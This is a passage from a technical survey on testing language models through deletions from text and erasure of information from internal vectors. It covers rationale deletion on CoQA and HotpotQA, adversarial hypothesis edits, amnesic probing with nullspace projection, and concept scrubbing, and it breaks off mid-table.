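It also gives the same answer to two questions that are equivalent given the text. BERT-large failed this second requirement on sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house". It answered 95% of simple questions about the colours correctly, but only 77% after the researchers reworded them without changing their meaning.

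Deleting text tests the first requirement. If $d(T)$ is the text $T$ without the information that supported the answer $A$, a faithful model answers $A$ for $T$ and something else for $d(T)$.

The main experiment used CoQA, a collection of conversations about short stories in which annotators had marked the rationale for each answer. One story is about a kitten named Cotton who lives in a barn. XLNet correctly answered "no" to "Did she live alone?", and still did so after the researchers deleted the sentence saying that Cotton wasn't alone. However, a person might also guess "no" because the remaining text mentions the farmer's horses, which weakens the example.

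Other stories contain the same information twice. In one, a girl says that her father has lost his job, and a friend repeats it later. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore cut off each story after the rationale, then deleted the sentences that contained the rationale. They found no stories in which an earlier sentence also gave the answer.

#### The answer word at the end

The models answer most CoQA questions by selecting a stretch of text from the story. If a deletion removed the only occurrence of the answer, the model could not repeat it and would pass the test automatically. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore put the answer back at the end of the story. In their example, the question asks where Alan goes after work. The story has two sentences: the first gives his workplace, an office, and the second says that he visits a nearby park afterwards. Deleting the second sentence and adding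 the answer leaves "Alan works in an office. park."

This fix creates a new problem, because a model that answers "park" may be following a clue that the researchers planted. The stray word is conspicuous and names the only place in the story other than the office, so a person who had to guess would choose it too. The researchers added the answer in this way to 5,351 of the 7,271 test cases (74%).

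They made a second test set to address the problem, ending each case with a full sentence containing the answer instead of the single word. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote these sentences. For Alan, the sentence might be "The park was full of people" (an invented example). The model succeeded in 4,329 cases, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The table gives the percentage of CoQA questions for which each model's answer exactly matched the original correct answer. Higher is better in the first column of results and worse in the others.

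| Model | Rationale present | Deleted, answer word added | Deleted, full sentence added | After retraining, word added | After retraining, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 5.4 | 36.3 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 32.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 6.4 | 22.2 |
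| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

With the stray word, the models still gave the old answer 44% to 58% of the time. RoBERTa's rate fell by about 23 percentage points when a full sentence replaced the word, so the word had helped it considerably. The other models' rates fell by only 2 to 12 points.

The stray word had an even clearer effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. RoBERTa-large matched the correct answer for 64.5% of questions with the full text and 70.0% after the deletion. A model can hardly understand a text better without the relevant sentences, so RoBERTa-large must have been picking out the added word. When a full sentence replaced that word, it matched the answer for 18.4% of questions. BERT and XLNet still gave the old answer more than half the time.

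The training data explains part of the failure. Only 1.3% of CoQA's training questions have "unknown" as the right answer, and HotpotQA has none, so these models had little or no training in declining to answer.

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that if a model repeats its answer after information is deleted, that information did not cause the answer. They also state a more cautious conclusion, that the information was not necessary, and the experiment supports only this second claim. A model may use the information when it is present and rely on another clue when it is missing.

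#### Retraining on deleted rationales

The last two columns of the table show the results of a simple remedy. The researchers trained new versions of the models to give the correct answer on full stories and on stories cut off after the rationale, and to answer "unknown" on stories without the rationale. Scores on full stories barely changed, except that XLNet-large dropped 3 points. On stories with the stray word, every model now repeated the old answer only 5% to 6% of the time.

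But the training examples also had the stray word, so a model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever a story ended with one. The full-sentence version tests for this by leaving out the stray word. RoBERTa did almost as well on this version, but XLNet still repeated the old answer about a fifth of the time, and BERT about a third. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the retrained models do not rely solely on superficial cues. This fits RoBERTa, but BERT lost most of its improvement without the stray word.

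On HotpotQA, all the retrained models repeated the old answer less than 3% of the time in both versions. However, every shortened text in the HotpotQA training data was unanswerable, so a model could have learned to answer "unknown" whenever a text was missing sentences, even irrelevant ones. The CoQA training data made this shortcut less useful by including shortened stories that still contained the answer. The researchers could have done the same for HotpotQA by adding texts that had lost only irrelevant sentences.

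Retraining also made the models answer "unknown" too often. XLNet-base gave that answer for 11% of the CoQA stories that ended with the rationale, up from 1% before retraining, although fewer than 1% of the questions were unanswerable.

The researchers also compared a summary vector, which the models use for answers such as "yes" and "unknown", before and after each deletion. They measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For CoQA, it averaged 0.88 to 0.98 in the original models and 0.27 to 0.55 in the retrained ones, so the retrained models' vectors were much more sensitive to the rationale. Answers can change substantially even when the similarity is high. In the original XLNet-large, it averaged 0.89, yet the deletion raised the share of "unknown" answers from 3% to 32%.

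Retraining on deletions did not significantly improve the models' accuracy when information was changed instead of removed. Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the rationales for 275 yes-or-no questions so that the correct answer was reversed. For "Was the house broken into?", they replaced a report that a door had been kicked in with one that the door was open and the killers might have been invited in. RoBERTa-large answered 94% of the questions correctly with the original rationales and 73% with the rewritten ones. The other models' accuracy also fell by about 20 points.

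#### InstructGPT and later models

The researchers also tested two of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. On CoQA with the stray word, text-davinci-002 gave exactly the old answer in 46% of cases and text-davinci-003 in 28%. With a full sentence, the figures were 40% and 17%. On HotpotQA, they ranged from 11% to 26%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for BERT because InstructGPT writes its own answers, and "He goes to the park" is not an exact match for "park". A score that gives partial credit for shared words was 12 to 18 points higher in every test. The researchers describe prompts that contained the text and the question, plus the two previous questions and answers for CoQA. They mention no instruction to say when the text lacked the answer, so a model that guessed to be helpful would count as unfaithful. HotpotQA's questions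 are also about facts from Wikipedia, which a large model may remember.

InstructGPT is several generations old, and the results of Deng and colleagues are a better guide to later models. They repeatedly deleted text from fact-checking evidence and found large differences between models of similar age.

#### Whole sentences and optional constituents

If deleting a whole sentence changes a model's answer, the researcher learns that something in the sentence mattered but can't tell which part. For example, "He goes to a nearby park after work" gives the place, its distance and the time, any of which could have affected the answer.

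Deleting only the optional constituent "after work" removes just the time and leaves "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park." The word "park" remains in a normal sentence, so nobody has to add it back. The gap is also harder to notice, and many people would still assume that Alan goes there after work. Such an experiment therefore needs people to judge the shortened texts, as they did for SufficientFacts. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead relied on rationales that annotators had marked in the full stories.

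Whole sentences do have practical advantages. A program can delete them without a parser, and the remaining sentences are all grammatical.

### When the answer should stay the same

Researchers have mostly tested whether models ignore irrelevant phrases by inserting the phrases rather than deleting them. Either way, they compare a text with the phrase to the same text without it.

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses insertions to test grammar. Its 34 sets of test sentences are available through SyntaxGym, an online platform for grammar tests. The models receive no special training for the tests. Researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to certain words in different sentences.

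One set tests clauses nested inside other clauses. "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" is correct, because artists paint and paintings deteriorate. "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted" has the verbs in the wrong order. A model passes if, after "The painting that the artist",

$$P(\text{painted deteriorated}) > P(\text{deteriorated painted}).$$

Hu and colleagues then inserted "who lived long ago" after "artist". The clause adds a fact about the artist but does not change which verb belongs to which noun, so a model that has learned the structure should still assign a higher probability to the correct order.

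Five of the sets have such paired versions. Two of them use sentences like "As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm". Readers tend to take "the waters" as what the ship crossed, and then stumble over "remained". A comma after "crossed" prevents the mistake, so it should make "remained" more probable. In the longer version, "the waters" becomes "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean", and the comma should still make "remained" more probable.

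GPT-2-XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, had nearly perfect scores on the five original sets, and the insertions did not affect its scores. Smaller models that Hu and colleagues trained themselves were less consistent. Among these, a type that learns to predict sentence structure along with the words did better with the insertions than a type that has only a built-in preference for nested structure.

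Each test is scored only as pass or fail, so the score can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot, just as the verdict can in fact-checking.

#### Adjuncts in TextFlint

Whether an answer should stay the same after a deletion also depends on the task. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that automatically edits texts to test how robust models are. Among other edits, it can insert an adverb before a verb, add or delete a branch of a dependency tree, or insert a clause. For example, it can turn "He loves NLP" (natural language processing) into "He, who was born in China, loves NLP".

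Such edits are fairly safe for testing a parser. Deleting "never" from "She never taught physics" leaves the subject and object of "taught" unchanged, so a parser should still find them, but it reverses the correct verdict for a fact-checking model. Inserting "hardly" into "I enjoyed the film" turns a positive review into a negative one, so Gui and colleagues are too optimistic about meaning when they say that adverbs suit most tasks because they can be inserted without considering structure or meaning.

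Raters found texts about as natural after the toolkit inserted a clause as before. Across 100 pairs of texts scored from 1 to 5, average plausibility was 3.37 before the insertion and 3.40 after it, and average grammaticality was 3.89 before and 3.95 after. These ratings would not detect an insertion that changed the right answer but left the text natural. Gui and colleagues also report large drops in accuracy across 95 models, but the drops they highlight come from other edits, such as reversing the sentiment of a review, so they are not evidence about adjuncts.

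#### Choosing edits by the logic of the sentence

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) takes meaning into account by using monotonicity to choose edits. The program is designed to cause errors in models that classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. It edits only the hypothesis, by replacing words or by inserting and deleting adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases.

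Deleting words from the hypothesis follows different rules from deleting evidence. Let $P$ be the premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $H^*$ the edited hypothesis.

- If $P$ entails $H$, the edit has to make the hypothesis weaker, so the program can delete modifiers in upward-monotone positions.
- If $P$ contradicts $H$, the edit has to make the hypothesis stronger. When $H^* \models H$, anything that rules out $H$ also rules out $H^*$. Here the program can delete modifiers in downward-monotone positions. "Some new members voted" contradicts "No new members voted", and it also contradicts "No members voted".

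When the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the program again makes the hypothesis stronger, but this can change the label. For example, the premise "She has no brother in Spain" leaves open whether she has a brother, but it contradicts the stronger hypothesis "She has a brother in Spain". Because of such problems, Zheng and Zhu had at least three people check each example, and counted an attack as successful only if most of them agreed with the intended label.

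An example from the comparison shows what happens without the rules. The premise "The purple alien did not throw balls" entails "The purple alien did not throw tennis balls". Clare, an older attack program, deleted "tennis" from the hypothesis and added "soccer" to the premise. The new premise rules out only soccer balls, so it does not entail the new hypothesis, and a model would be right to stop answering "entails". NatLogAttack instead added "on her cellphone" to the hypothesis. The entailment still holds, but the sentence is strange, which could itself cause a wrong answer.

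With edits that should have preserved the answer, the program made BERT answer wrongly in 36% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and RoBERTa in 37% to 56%. These figures combine all types of edit. The search could also try up to 500 edits for each pair of sentences, so the figures are much higher than the error rate for a single deletion would be.

Deletions apparently fooled the models more easily than insertions did. On a dataset designed to test monotonicity, successful attacks on BERT took an average of 30 attempts in upward positions and 55 in downward ones. Zheng and Zhu explain that the program relied more on insertions in downward positions, and that insertions were more likely to fail.

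The program can also look for edits that should change the answer. The premise "She's wearing a nice big hat" does not settle whether "She's wearing a nice straw hat" is true, but RoBERTa still answered that the first sentence entails the second. It was much easier to make RoBERTa wrongly keep an answer than wrongly change one. When the right answer changed from "entails" to "neither", attacks succeeded in 51% to 57% of cases and needed three to five attempts on average, compared with 34 to 46 for successful attacks that preserved the right answer.

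### When the output should shift in a predicted direction

Many deletions should change how strongly a model favours an answer without necessarily changing the answer. A researcher with a theory of how the model produces its answers can predict the direction of the change, then delete the words to test the prediction.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this with rules extracted from the models' internal vectors. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent language model, for each of six tasks, such as detecting spam or toxic comments. Their method translates the vectors into words from the model's vocabulary, using an estimate of how a change in each vector would affect the last layer. A variable named "hate" counts as active if "hate" is among the three highest-ranked words for at least one vector in the layers they examined. The word need not appear in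 the text, and in the toxicity task only 1.5% of activations matched a word that did.

For each task, Gao and colleagues chose 16 variables and fitted a simple scoring rule:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j c_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the starting score. The rule predicts "toxic" if $z$ is above zero. On average, these rules reproduced 88.8% of the models' decisions on new texts.

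A rule can match a model's decisions without identifying the words that influence them, so the researchers tested the rules with deletions:

1. They found the active variable that contributed most to the score, whether positively or negatively.
2. They located the words where it was active and deleted them.
3. They predicted that the model's preference would move in the direction opposite to the variable's weight. If "hate" had a positive weight, the model should lean less towards "toxic".
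4. They compared the result with deletions of the same number of random words from the same text.

In one comment, "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words lowered the difference between the model's raw scores for "toxic" and the other label from 7.00 to −6.13, so the model no longer classified the comment as "toxic". Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the "toxic" classification.

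The table shows how often the model's preference moved in the predicted direction.

| Task | Texts tested | Words chosen by the rule | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 164 of 300 | 74% | 59% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 401 of 600 | 56% | 47% |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57% | 46% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 482 of 600 | 51% | 39% |
| Toxicity | 219 of 600 | 59% | 38% |
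| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68% | 62% |

The rules beat random deletion on all six tasks, by 6.7 to 21.5 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant. The words deleted under the rules therefore mattered more than average. But the rules' predictions were often poor. The preference moved as predicted only 51% of the time on film reviews, and 61% of the time on average over the six tasks.

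For toxicity, the random deletions moved the preference in the predicted direction only 38% of the time, rather than the 50% one might have assumed. This may be because deleting neutral words leaves the offensive ones as a larger share of the comment, which makes it look more toxic. Without this comparison, 59% would seem barely better than chance.

Random words are still an imperfect control because they include words like "the" and "of", while the rules may tend to select words with more content, such as "dark" and "shameless". Part of the advantage could come from this difference, and a method that deleted any adjective might have the same advantage. The test also records only the direction of each change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a reversed prediction.

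Gao and colleagues point out that one deletion can affect several variables at once. Removing "dark" and "shameless" switched off the "hate" variable and three others. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the selected words affect the model, but it can't isolate the effect of a single variable.

The researchers also required only that each deletion remove less than half of the text, so both the selected and the random deletions could leave ungrammatical sentences. Deleting single optional modifiers, with other optional modifiers as controls, would mostly avoid this. Testing larger models would also be useful, because Gao and colleagues extracted rules from models with up to about 4 billion parameters but ran the deletion test only on the version with 0.8 billion.

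## Removing information from representations: amnesic probing

Gao and colleagues found their variables in a model's vectors but tested them by deleting words from the text. Amnesic probing removes a property from the vectors themselves. Elazar and colleagues used it to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. In a 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues broke the method into steps, which come to the following:

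1. Run sentences through the model and record the vector for each word.
2. Train a probe to predict the property from these vectors. If it does no better than guessing, stop, because there is nothing to remove.
3. Alter the vectors so that a probe can no longer read the property.
4. Train a new probe on the altered vectors to confirm this.
5. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

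If the predictions get worse, the model was probably using the property, unless the alteration also damaged something else. The model's weights stay the same, unlike in CausaLM, which retrains BERT.

### Iterative nullspace projection

For the third step, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method to stop classifiers from using gender or race, for example when sorting biographies by profession.

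The method relies on linear classifiers. To tell nouns from verbs, a linear classifier multiplies each number in a word's vector $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the score is $w^\top x$, and the classifier answers "noun" above some threshold and "verb" below it. Only the part of $x$ that points along $w$ affects the score. The directions that have no effect on the score make up the classifier's nullspace. Projecting $x$ onto the nullspace removes the part along $w$ and keeps everything else:

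$$Px = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w, \qquad P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

Here $P$ is the projection matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that the classifier has learned the weights $w = (2, 1)$. Then $w^\top w = 5$, and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table applies this matrix to four words with made-up vectors.

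| Word | Vector | Score | Vector after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (noun) | (3, 1) | 7 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 |
| prison (noun) | (1, 2) | 4 | (−0.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| teach (verb) | (−1, −1) | −3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 |
| eat (verb) | (−1, −3) | −5 | (1.0, −2.0) | 0 |

The original classifier separated the nouns from the verbs perfectly, but it now gives every word a score of 0. "Dog" and "teach" even have the same vector. A new classifier could still do better than chance, though. If it answered "noun" whenever the first number was negative, it would be right about three of the four words. One projection is therefore not enough, and the method repeats it:

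1. Train a linear classifier on the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto its nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the projection matrices from $m$ rounds, the complete removal is

$$P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1.$$

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each round removes directions at right angles to those already removed. In the example, a second round would reduce all four vectors to (0, 0), erasing all their remaining information. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so they can lose many directions and still contain a lot of information. When a property has more than two labels, the classifier has one set of weights per label, so each round can remove as many directions as there are labels.

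Even a property with two values can occupy many directions. In pre-BERT word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove the distinction between words associated with men and words associated with women. After they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", a linear classifier could still tell the two groups apart with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions found by the algorithm reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

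After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover the distinction with 85.0% accuracy, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use. Elazar and colleagues point out in their talk that this suits BERT's last layer, because the model then only multiplies the vectors by a matrix to score each possible word. Each score is a weighted sum, like a linear classifier's. Earlier layers feed into layers that can combine information in more complicated ways.

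### Measuring the damage

Elazar and colleagues measured the change in BERT's behaviour in two ways. The simpler measure is how often BERT's top prediction is the correct word. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after the removal. If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ before and after, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

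The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and it can detect changes that don't affect accuracy. Suppose only two words are possible and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The top prediction is the same, but the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

An ideal removal would erase all trace of the property and leave everything else intact. Any large change to the vectors could lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls.

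The first control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. It serves the same purpose as deleting a random span of equal length from a text. If the random removal does as much damage as the targeted one, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

The second control restores the true labels. For example, the researchers add 32 numbers identifying the part of speech to each word's altered vector, then retrain the final step that turns vectors into words. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the removal must have taken other information too.

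This second control is easy to pass. Supplying labels and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed. Retraining may also help the final step make better use of damaged vectors. Retraining the final step on the altered vectors without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels.

Removing information can have a larger effect than a random control without being selective. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations? (2026)*, switching off features associated with grammatical errors made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected, and did so more than switching off random features. But in most cases it also changed the probability of grammatical sentences.

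### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from the last layer of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models:

- the dependency label, which gives a word's relation to the word it attaches to, such as subject or object (41 labels)
- the fine-grained part of speech, which separates, for example, past-tense verbs from other verbs (45 labels)
- the coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb (12 labels)
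- the type of named entity, such as person or place (19 labels)
- whether a phrase starts at the word
- whether a phrase ends at the word

They ran the experiment with and without masking. In the unmasked version, the word that BERT has to predict is in the input, so the task is mostly copying and accuracy starts at 94%. The table shows the results in percent, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in brackets.

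| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
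| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by only 4, and accuracy recovered when the labels were restored. Accuracy fell further for dependency labels, but that result is harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vectors. Random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much, and restoring the labels brought it back only to 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues infer that the removal had also taken out unrelated information.

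Even the comparison with random removal may not be stable when so many directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment, and random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both dependency labels and fine-grained part-of-speech tags.

In the masked version, BERT has to predict a hidden word from the context, as in its original training. Accuracy starts at 57% to 58%.

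| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Phrase start | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
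| Phrase end | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The result for dependency labels provides no evidence here, because the procedure removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions. Nothing was left, so targeted and random removal gave identical results. The 4.7% accuracy is what one would expect if BERT predicted the same common word every time.

Coarse part of speech again mattered, but far more for some words than for others. Accuracy on masked conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Knowing that a missing word is a determiner narrows the choice to a handful of words, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Without this information, BERT often predicted a noun or verb in place of a grammatical word, such as "rotate" for "and". It did so for 200 of 12,700 determiners,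 conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 after it.

A cruder experiment removed only the distinction between one part of speech and all the others, again for masked words. Removing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered overall accuracy from 57.0% to 51.0%. Removing the one between nouns and other words lowered it to 55.8%, slightly below the 56.1% to 56.5% left by random removals. BERT therefore relies on some part-of-speech distinctions much more than others.

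### Results by layer

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from the output of earlier layers and let the remaining layers run normally. Later layers could sometimes rebuild what was missing. With unmasked words, removing coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from layers after the seventh lowered it by 17 to 46 points. With masked words, later layers recovered little of what was removed from the second layer. Probes on them reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label.

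Removing a property often did the most harm at layers other than those where a probe could read it most easily. For masked words, probes could read coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. For unmasked words, probes were more than 80% accurate at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with the random control. Elazar and colleagues contrast this with Tenney and colleagues, who argued from probes in 2019 that part of speech matters mainly in BERT's early layers. Tenney and colleagues used the larger version of BERT, so the two results are not directly comparable.

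### Phrase boundaries

The results for phrase starts and ends are the most relevant to constituents. For unmasked words, a probe could predict both properties well, but removing them raised word accuracy by 0.21 points for starts and 0.32 for ends, while random removal lowered it slightly. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this stage, and that they even slightly harm its predictions.

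In the masked setting, by contrast, accuracy fell by 0.82 points when phrase starts were removed and 1.52 when phrase ends were removed, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random removal. These effects are small but consistent with BERT making some use of the boundaries. They were largest in the middle of the network, at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end.

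The labels also capture only a small part of the information about a constituent, namely whether a phrase starts or ends at a given word. In "Diveroli was sentenced to four years in federal prison", they show that a phrase starts at "in" and that one ends at "prison". They do not show that these are the same phrase, what kind of phrase it is, or what it modifies. BERT could encode all of that in a different form, and removing the label information would not affect it.

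Removing information about a phrase's boundaries also wouldn't hide what the phrase says. The words "in federal prison" would still be in the text, and other words' vectors might still contain information from them. Deleting the phrase removes the fact about the prison, but doesn't test whether the model had treated the three words as a unit. So a fact-checking model could depend heavily on a phrase even if removing the boundary information had no effect.

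As with deletions from text, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that a model does not use a property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey co-written by Elazar, note that the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) gives an example involving attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pass information between words. Some heads consistently connect a verb to its subject. When the researchers forced these heads to connect the verb to a different noun, the model's predictions still fitted the subject better than that noun, so the information must have reached the verb by another route.

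### Probe accuracy and importance

Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for predicting unmasked words. Calculated from the unmasked results, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy is about −0.09. (The paper prints it as 8.5, apparently meaning 0.085, with the sign depending on how one measures importance.)

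This result is weaker than it looks. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy the most, but it also meant removing the most directions, and removing as many random directions would have caused most of that loss. If importance is instead measured as the loss beyond the random control, the rank correlation rises to about 0.6. This measure is also flawed, because the random control for dependency labels had already left BERT with very little accuracy to lose. With only six properties, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

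A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information from the last layer did not hurt the model's predictions of unmasked words. Probe accuracy was slightly lower for fine-grained part of speech than for named entities, but removing part of speech hurt predictions much more, even after subtracting the effect of the random control. These cases fit the earlier evidence that a model may not use information a probe can read, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship between probe accuracy and importance to the model's predictions.

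### Scrubbing phrase structure from every layer

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) tested whether a model uses syntactic structure when it handles familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. They removed information about phrase boundaries from the whole model instead of one layer.

They trained a small Transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese, and another to turn English sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing. In the 80,000 training sentences for each task, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup".

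Deleting the optional constituent "in the room" would leave "The friend gave the girl a hat", which no longer contains the structure that the experiment is about. Kumon and Yanaka explain that they edited vectors because alternative inputs were difficult to define in this setting.

They took two sets of labels from Elazar and colleagues, one marking where phrases begin and end and the other giving dependency relations. To remove this information, they used LEACE, a method that calculates the removal directly instead of training one classifier after another. They applied it to the first layer, passed the altered vectors to the second layer, applied it again, and continued through the whole model, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Removing a property at every layer gives later layers less chance to rebuild it.

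Kumon and Yanaka also found a subnetwork, a part of the trained model that handles the new sentences better than the whole model does. They used some of the new sentences to learn which weights to switch off. The table shows the percentage of new sentences for which the output was exactly right before any scrubbing.

| New position of the phrase | Task | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
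| Indirect object | Translation | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Indirect object | Semantic parsing | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Subject | Translation | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Subject | Semantic parsing | 0.1 | 12.4 |

Scrubbing all phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Scrubbing all dependency relations also reduced accuracy to almost zero in semantic parsing, but reduced it less in translation.

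Kumon and Yanaka learned more from narrower removals. In one, they scrubbed only the boundaries involved when a prepositional phrase modifies an indirect object. If the subnetwork depended on recognising that structure, its accuracy on these sentences should have fallen to about zero. It fell by much less, so the subnetwork must have had some other way of getting many of them right. The equivalent removal for subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as scrubbing all boundaries. Scrubbing the boundaries for direct objects improved accuracy on subjects, especially in semantic parsing, apparently because the subnetwork had learned to associate prepositional phrases too closely with direct objects.

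Kumon and Yanaka checked the removal in two ways. First, they trained probes on the scrubbed vectors, and almost none of the probes labelled even one sentence entirely correctly. This is weak evidence that the removal was complete, because a probe that labelled 60% of words correctly would label fewer than 1% of ten-word sentences without a mistake if its errors were independent. Second, they tested whether the vectors could still support word-by-word translation, which doesn't require syntax. After they scrubbed the phrase boundaries, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% for the whole model, and from about 88% to 84% for one translation subnetwork and 81% for the other. The scrubbing had done some unrelated damage, but far too little to explain an accuracy near zero.

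These results do not contradict those for BERT. Kumon and Yanaka removed information about phrase boundaries from every layer, and their tasks required a complete translation or formula, whereas BERT had to predict single words. Their sentences also came from a small artificial grammar, in which phrase boundaries may provide more information about a sentence's structure than they do in ordinary English.

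### Erasing a "removed" marker

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used nullspace projection on larger models, including CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models read descriptions of objects in seven numbered boxes, then instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and had to state what a box contained.

The researchers first compared texts with and without the "remove" sentence. Adding the sentence made the removed object a less likely answer relative to other objects, even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question. This suggested that the models represented the object as removed but not which box it had been in.

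To look for such a marker, Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could predict this from the vector for the object's name and, more accurately, from the vector for the box number. The researchers then projected each of these vectors onto the probe's nullspace, one layer at a time, and generated the model's answer.

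Erasing the marker from the object's name in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it from the box number did not, even though the probe was more accurate there. Reversing the marker at the box number, in the style of the related method AlterRep, did not work either. The models were therefore using a marker attached to the object alone.

A model that works this way should make mistakes whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples for each of three such situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the marker then restored the object. The first figure in each pair is for CodeLlama and the second for Llama.

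| Situation | Object wrongly left out | Restored by erasing the marker |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | 84%, 49% | 66%, 59% |
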